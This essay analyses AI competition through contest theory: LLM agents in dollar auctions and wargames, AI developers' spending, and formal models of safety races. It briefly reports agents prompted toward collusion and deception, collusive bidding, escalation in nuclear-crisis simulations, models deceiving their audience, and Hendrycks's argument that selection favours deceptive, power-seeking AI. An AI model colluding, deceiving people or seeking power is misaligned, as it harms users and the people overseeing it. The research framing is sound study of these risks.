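In a dollar auction, two players take turns raising their bids for a dollar, and the loser also pays its last bid. At a hackathon in October 2023, Broadley and Huang ran 50 games between agents built on gpt-3.5-turbo (*Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*). They told the agents that the main objective was to win, by collaboration, collusion or deception if necessary, and let them message each other. Twenty games never finished, mostly because the agents kept talking. In the other thirty, bids rarely passed $1.

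Suppose two players bid for a $1 prize in steps of 5 cents, and both pay their bids. A player who quits at 45 cents when its rival has bid 50 ends up 95 cents behind, and one who quits at $2.00 when its rival has bid $2.05 also ends up 95 cents behind. Two players who maximized only relative payoff would therefore keep bidding until their money ran out. These agents quit earlier, so they were clearly not maximizing relative payoff alone, although the prompt told them to win.

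The prompt's wording affected how the agents behaved. When an earlier prompt told them to maximise gains and minimise losses, three of four games never started because one agent declined to bid. ChatGPT also made the same plain mistake three times in a row in trials against a human, bidding up to $1 and then giving up, losing the dollar it had bid.

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) reports that agents in wars of attrition also tended to end the game early, even without extra training. This does not suggest overspending. It is consistent with equilibria in which one side leaves immediately, and with the behavior of human subjects who gave up sooner than theory predicts.

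The hawk–dove game is called Snowdrift or Chicken in this literature. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) examined whether the structure of a game or the story around it drives a model's choices. According to Teo, its games included Snowdrift, and every model was sensitive to framing. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) includes Chicken among its five games. In both studies, the models do not evolve between games.

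### Why unchanged models bid too much or too little

When losers keep their money, agents often bid too little. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that agents cooperate instead of playing the Nash equilibrium if the prompt covers several rounds and says that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) compared two wordings of the instructions in 24 runs of a two-bidder auction from March 2024. Agents earned an average of 11.5% of the prize's value with one wording and 0.6% with the other. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a separate model judged the bidding clearly collusive in 75% of games with Grok 4 and 23% with GPT-4o.

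Some overbidding is miscalculation. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a benchmark in which agents bid for cards, three of the weaker models raised their own bids in more than 74% of rounds, although no rival had bid since. DeepSeek-V3.2 once raised its bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else was bidding. Spite cannot explain this, because there was no rival left to harm. The best models also bid more towards the end of the game, but so did simple programs that never overbid, because completing a set was worth more by then.

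Whether an agent decides alone or with others can also affect its behavior. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested whether models stick to a failing decision because of what they have already invested, a habit they might have learned from human writing. Over 6,500 trials, they rarely did so when deciding alone, but the rate reached 99.2% when they decided among equals. The Colonel Blotto tournament in *Not Yet* (2026), where people beat the models, could not test for overspending because every player had a fixed budget to divide between battlefields.

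### Crisis simulations

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put some of the most capable models of the time in simulated nuclear crises. In one scenario, an opponent plans to overthrow the agent's government. According to the prompt, defeat would mean prison or execution for the leaders and the end of national independence, and "all options must be considered".

An agent that escalates in that scenario may be following cues in the text, or it may be calculating correctly. Like Grafen's desperados, a government that will not survive defeat has almost no future to protect, so it should fight even at poor odds, regardless of how many other states there are. A test for relative payoff would need to keep the threat the same and change only which states' results count in the comparison.

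*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) leaves most of the story out of its scenario. Two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends once either attacks. Each agent also gives its reasoning, although the stated reason may not be the real one. Because the prompt contains no threat, an attack would be harder to attribute to the scenario, but an agent could still attack out of fear of being attacked first.

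*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple steps available to any user substantially reduced escalation. This suggests that escalation in wargames depends on how people set up the model rather than being a fixed trait. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had found that an earlier generation of models escalated even in scenarios with no initial conflict, with GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 escalating least. Threatening wording can't explain the escalation in those neutral scenarios, but the models may have been imitating the many human texts about war.

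### An experiment that would test the theory

Pilgrim and colleagues' market would need only a few changes. Agents would meet in pairs and spend points on a 100-point prize, split in proportion to their spending so that luck played no part. Each agent could spend up to 200 points, because under a limit of 100, random choices would average 50, which is also the stable effort in a closed pair. The agents would not know how their spending affected what they received, so they could not recall a textbook answer.

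Prompts would then spread within comparison groups of different sizes, each with a chance proportional to its earnings. Copying only the highest earner would not work in groups of four or more. Any effort level between 25 and 50 points that all agents shared could last there, because a mutant would have to out-earn the agents outside its contest as well as its rival. Calculating agents would spend 25 points each in groups of any size. Agents selected on relative payoff should spend 50 points each in a group of two, 33.3 in a group of four and 26.3 in a group of 20.

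A control in which prompts spread at random would show how much rewording alone changes spending. Miscalculation should move spending towards the middle of the permitted range, so doubling the limit from 200 to 400 points should increase spending.

A second version, with agents that know the rules, could test the remaining explanations. If wording matters, spending should change when the prompt is paraphrased, and Teo proposes at least five paraphrases. If models imitate people, spending should also depend on how the rival is described. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports that people hold back when their competitor is labelled an optimising machine. Neither effect gives a reason to expect spending to fall from 50 points to about 26 as the comparison group grows from 2 agents to 20.

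## What the models predict for AI systems competing for compute, users and markets

An experimenter can set the prize for a group of AI agents and choose whose results they learn from. To make predictions about a real market with the formulas, someone must first establish five facts about it. These facts differ between companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the software agents that run on those models.

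| | Developers | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Profit from customers, or access to scarce chips | A task, or computing time |
| Costly effort | Training, data centres, selling below cost | Tokens, fees, waiting |
| Whose results count | Rival developers, or every firm that wants capital | Agents on one platform, or agents everywhere |
| What spreads | Strategies that managers copy, and firms that attract money | Prompts and models that users copy |
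| Relative or absolute success | Depends on what investors and boards reward | Depends on whether the operator ranks agents or pays for results |

A developer that fails to win customers can still rent out its chips, so only part of what it paid for them counts as effort. The fourth row is the hardest to fill in because few developers go out of business. Selection would have to work through managers who imitate a successful rival or investors who move their money to one. Investors reward relative payoff if they back whichever of two developers earns more, but not if they judge each developer by whether it beats a government bond.

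### Four developers or four thousand agents

Suppose four equally able developers compete for customers worth 100 in profit, and each wins a share of them equal to its share of total spending (r = 1). If each maximises its own profit, they spend 75 in total. If they learn only from each other and selection acts on relative payoff, they spend 100. Selection raises spending by only a third here because profit-maximising developers already spend three-quarters of the prize's value.

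Selection can add more waste when rivals sell below cost until one of them leaves the market. Suppose the four rivals meet in pairs, in two separate markets, and all learn from each other. In a contest for shares, each pair spends 50 under self-interest and 66.7 under selection. In a war of attrition, each pair spends 100 under self-interest and 200 under selection. Contests to outlast a rival should therefore waste more than contests for shares, and selection should widen the gap.

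At the other extreme, if 4,000 software agents with separate prompts compete in pairs, and users copy successful prompts from anywhere in the population, each pair spends 50.01 instead of 50.

But those 4,000 agents may all run on four models, and a developer that retrains a model changes a thousand copies at once. N is then effectively 4 if copies of the same model never compete with each other, for instance because customers always take bids from two different suppliers. In that case each pair spends 66.7. If the agents meet at random, though, about a quarter of each copy's rivals are copies of the same model. When one model's copies start to spend more, they harm each other as often as they harm the copies of any other model, and the total falls back to 50.01. (This applies the earlier formula for mutants that meet each other, and is not from a published paper.) Finding N therefore requires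 knowing which agents meet as well as how many models there are.

### What developers spend

The largest sums go into data centres. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year.

To calculate the rate of dissipation from this, we need the value of the prize. Suppose, very roughly, that the four firms spend $730 billion on a single prize. With r = 1, the prize would be worth about $970 billion if the firms are calculating players, and $730 billion if selection on relative payoff has shaped their behaviour. Nobody can value the prize precisely enough to tell these apart. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation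 of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, which is the same four-to-three ratio as between the two prize values.

The developers' own accounts are easier to compare. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports the Financial Times's figures for third-quarter losses. Tom’s Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) gives the revenues for that quarter.

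| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | Almost $17 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Cost per dollar of revenue | $2.35 | $1.03 |

OpenAI's loss includes pay in shares, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026). Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) cites a lower figure of $10.9 billion from the Wall Street Journal.

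Anthropic's lead is new. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), while Anthropic had $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The same Hindustan Times article reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That figure is misleading because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, mainly because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, about half of its operating costs.

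In a two-player contest with r = 1, the bigger spender comes out ahead until the two together spend more than the prize. OpenAI spent about $23.5 billion in the quarter and Anthropic about $17.6 billion, and OpenAI came out far behind. If the two were equally able and the prize arrived at once, as the formula assumes, this would mean that they are already overspending. But Anthropic may get more from each dollar, and OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

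It is also doubtful that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a war of attrition, because in the classic model both sides lose by waiting. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts OpenAI's expected cash outflow at another $40 billion in 2027, a rate that its reserve of over $100 billion could cover for more than two years. Anthropic's operations, by contrast, brought in about $2.6 billion of cash in the third quarter, and at that rate it can afford to stay in the contest indefinitely.

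### Why high spending proves little

Much of this money buys something useful. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) reports annual growth of 103% for Google's cloud business, 48% for Microsoft's and 39% for Amazon's, so customers are using the new data centres. When a developer sells below cost, customers gain part of what it loses, as in Ireland's markets where a small comparison group pushed prices down.

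The prize may also grow with the effort. Suppose every unit the four developers spend adds half a unit to the prize, which starts at 100. Each unit then costs them half a unit net, so they spend twice as much as they would for a fixed prize of 100: 150 under self-interest and 200 under selection. The prize grows to 175 in the first case and 200 in the second, so dissipation is 86% and 100%. An analyst who compared spending with the original prize would wrongly find overdissipation in both cases.

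Competition can also reduce the value of the prize. In *Power Couple* (2026), two developers choose how capable their models will be and then set prices. Rivalry can lower the return to further capability, so they might invest less than a monopolist would.

Spending close to the full value of the prize would not be evidence of selection, because other mechanisms can produce it too. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that five to ten calculating players who move one after another spend very nearly the whole value of the prize, and AI developers do announce their plans in turn. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) finds almost the same when players compete repeatedly to be the incumbent, because a changing environment gives all of them a reason to keep competing. The switch in revenue between OpenAI and Anthropic looks a lot like that.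 Ordinary optimism could also raise spending this far: four self-interested developers who overestimate the prize by a third would spend 100 in total, exactly what they would spend under selection.

The developers also have financial ties to one another. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A company that owns part of a rival loses money when it harms that rival. If two developers each counted a tenth of the other's profit as their own, each would spend 22.5 instead of the 25 they would spend in the Nash equilibrium.

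Investors can also put their money into another industry, which widens the comparison group. If they give half the weight to rival developers and half to unrelated firms, total spending under Ireland's formula is 87.5 instead of 100. There is some sign that investors consider more than how developers compare with one another. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 12.3% of its market value in a day after reporting that its cloud revenue had doubled, while Microsoft's shares rose. One day's share prices can have many causes, but investors were clearly not rewarding growth regardless of its cost.

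### Races in which everyone can lose

Most formal models of AI races are about safety, not money. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams each choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is that team's "enmity". If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

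Capabilities are random and lie between 0 and μ. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning at the rate 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Balancing the two gives

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that exceeds 1. The more teams there are, the more danger.

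The highest enmity that Armstrong and colleagues consider, e = 1, describes a team that cares only about itself and gets nothing when it loses. Despite the term "enmity", teams in this model are therefore never spiteful, and the disasters result from self-interest.

Schaffer's test, which they do not apply, gives a different level of safety:

s = μ(n−1)/n²

Enmity has dropped out. A disaster that leaves every team with nothing does not change who is ahead, so selection on relative payoff counts only the winner's lost lead as a cost. With μ = 2, the chance of disaster is:

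| Teams | Self-interest, e = ½ | Self-interest, e = 1 | Selection on relative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% | 82% |

The difference is largest when self-interested teams would have been careful. A habit of cutting corners can't spread after a disaster that kills everyone, but it could spread through earlier races that happened to end well.

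*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does let selection act on safety. In its model, developers race in pairs for a large prize. A developer that ignores safety works s times as fast (s here is speed), but loses everything with probability p. When the prize is near, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour wins out under imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these limits the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off if all were safe, but imitation makes everyone unsafe.

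Their population has 100 members. Applying the same imitation rule to smaller populations raises the upper limit to 87% with four developers and to 100% with two, where an unsafe developer always does better on average than a safe rival. Below the lower limit, enforcing safety would leave the developers worse off. Han and colleagues also find that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking when the prize is far away. Both conclusions are based on a measure of welfare that mainly counts what developers earn, so a regulator who also counts harm to the public would set different thresholds.

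Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar race. Their preregistered hypotheses were not supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, participants chose the unsafe option more often after their rival had done so, and tended to choose it when they were behind. Concern for relative payoff and self-interest explain this behaviour equally well, because a player who falls behind is also less likely to get the prize.

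Writers disagree about whether racing is in anyone's interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that racing is the only rational strategy when the winner takes nearly everything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, in effect, that racers overestimate V and underestimate what they lose by racing, since the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. If selection acts on relative payoff, settling this dispute would not stop the race, because a strategy can spread even when it is bad for everyone.

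### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will produce AI agents that deceive, gain power and take over human roles. He starts from Richard Lewontin's premise that natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) holds that AIs meet all three conditions. It counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more capable but less understandable successors, since that reduces human control. Selfishness in this sense, like spite, does not require anyone to intend the harm.

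The three conditions are plausible, but they establish only that something will be selected, not what. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, accurate prompts spread when mistakes cost money, and short, careless prompts spread when each word cost money. Developers also choose which models to keep, much as breeders choose dogs, and customers can abandon a model that harms them. This is a good reply where customers notice the harm but a weak one where they don't, and El and Zou's models won approval by deceiving their audience.

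Hendrycks's argument doesn't depend on the population being small, because selfishness can be advantageous in a population of any size. But spite is advantageous only when the comparison group is small, so his conclusion would not by itself imply overdissipation.

### Rules for dividing compute and profits

Animals that respect ownership avoid fights over territory. The closest counterpart for developers is a long-term contract for chips and data centres. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) puts Alphabet's future purchases and leases at over $1 trillion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Courts enforce these contracts, so they don't depend on anyone's readiness to fight. But they may only move the contest earlier, as firms rush to reserve capacity. And if the same firms held the chips permanently, the others would have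 little to lose, like Grafen's desperados. Allocations that expire would give firms that miss out a reason to wait.

Overspending is easier to prevent among software agents because the platform's operator can allocate computing time by lottery. Two agents that want the same hour then spend nothing competing for it, and each has an even chance of getting it. A queue would work less well if agents could spend resources to arrive sooner.

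*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would let developers share compute and data for a fee. The fee would equal the extra risk of catastrophe that faster progress creates, and developers that bypassed the intermediary would lose access to later deals. Sharing might reduce duplicated spending. The proposal relies on its benefits far exceeding the fee and on starting before progress becomes too fast.

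Another approach is to shrink the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with a promise by the winner to share its gains. In the contest between four developers, a winner that gave 30% of the prize to outsiders would reduce total spending from 75 to 52.5 under self-interest and from 100 to 70 under selection. Giving that 30% to the three losers would reduce the totals further, to 45 and 60, because losing then hurts less. However, sharing would not make the AI any safer under selection on relative payoff, since enmity has no effect there. Liability might make it safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment. A developer that has to pay for its own accidents falls behind its rivals, whereas a shared disaster leaves the ranking unchanged.

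### Disclosure and agreements to slow down

Animal fights are shorter when the rivals can assess each other, because the weaker one leaves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the weaker teams stay in the race, and information makes the race more dangerous. With four teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any capabilities, 60% if each team knows only its own, and 61% if all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety just enough to keep the second team from catching up. Publishing test results would therefore help more when the leading developer is further ahead.

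*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two self-interested firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop. The further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' income. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in finite time under fairly general conditions. In one example, they stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if being ahead brings no extra market share, but if it does, the leader stops between about 1.9 and 3.5.

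If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium. Past a certain point each firm wants the other to stop first, so the race becomes a war of attrition. Faster news usually helps, but not if the firms distrust each other. In a deliberately extreme example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and would ever stop. If the model's periods are read as years, an agreement to stop together can hold when a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to be discovered. With faster news, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months, so a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse.

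Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. If they meant it, they care about more than relative payoff, like the pairs of laboratory subjects who agreed to spend less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

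This is because, in the contest model, whoever carries on while the others cut back gains the most, as with the five applicants. But a developer's refusal to slow down unilaterally doesn't show what its motives are. At the Nash level, a self-interested developer would also refuse, because cutting back would reduce its profit.

### Predictions that could fail

The level of spending cannot separate selection on relative payoff from self-interest, but changes in it might. For a prize of 100 and r = 1, the two make these predictions:

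| Change | Total under self-interest | Total under selection |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four developers merge, leaving three equals | Falls from 75 to 66.7 | Stays at 100 |
| A fifth developer joins the four | Rises from 75 to 80 | Stays at 100 |
| Investors start giving half the weight to firms outside AI | Stays at 75 | Falls from 100 to 87.5 |
| Pairs among four rivals try to outlast each other instead of competing for shares | Rises from 50 to 100 | Rises from 66.7 to 200 |
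| Agents built on four models start to meet copies of themselves at random | Stays at 50 | Falls from 66.7 to 50 |

The changes in the first two rows are the easiest to observe, but their effects are the hardest to interpret because a merger or a new entrant also changes the market's expected value. The test in the third row would work better if some developers benchmarked managers' pay against direct rivals and others benchmarked it against a broad share index. If both groups spent the same share of the expected prize, that would be evidence against selection on relative payoff.

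The last row offers the cleanest test, because a platform operator can change only the pairing and hold the prize fixed. For several rounds before and after the change, users would have to choose between models by their net earnings. If spending stayed at 50 throughout, or remained at 66.7 after copies began to meet each other, the explanation would be wrong for those agents.
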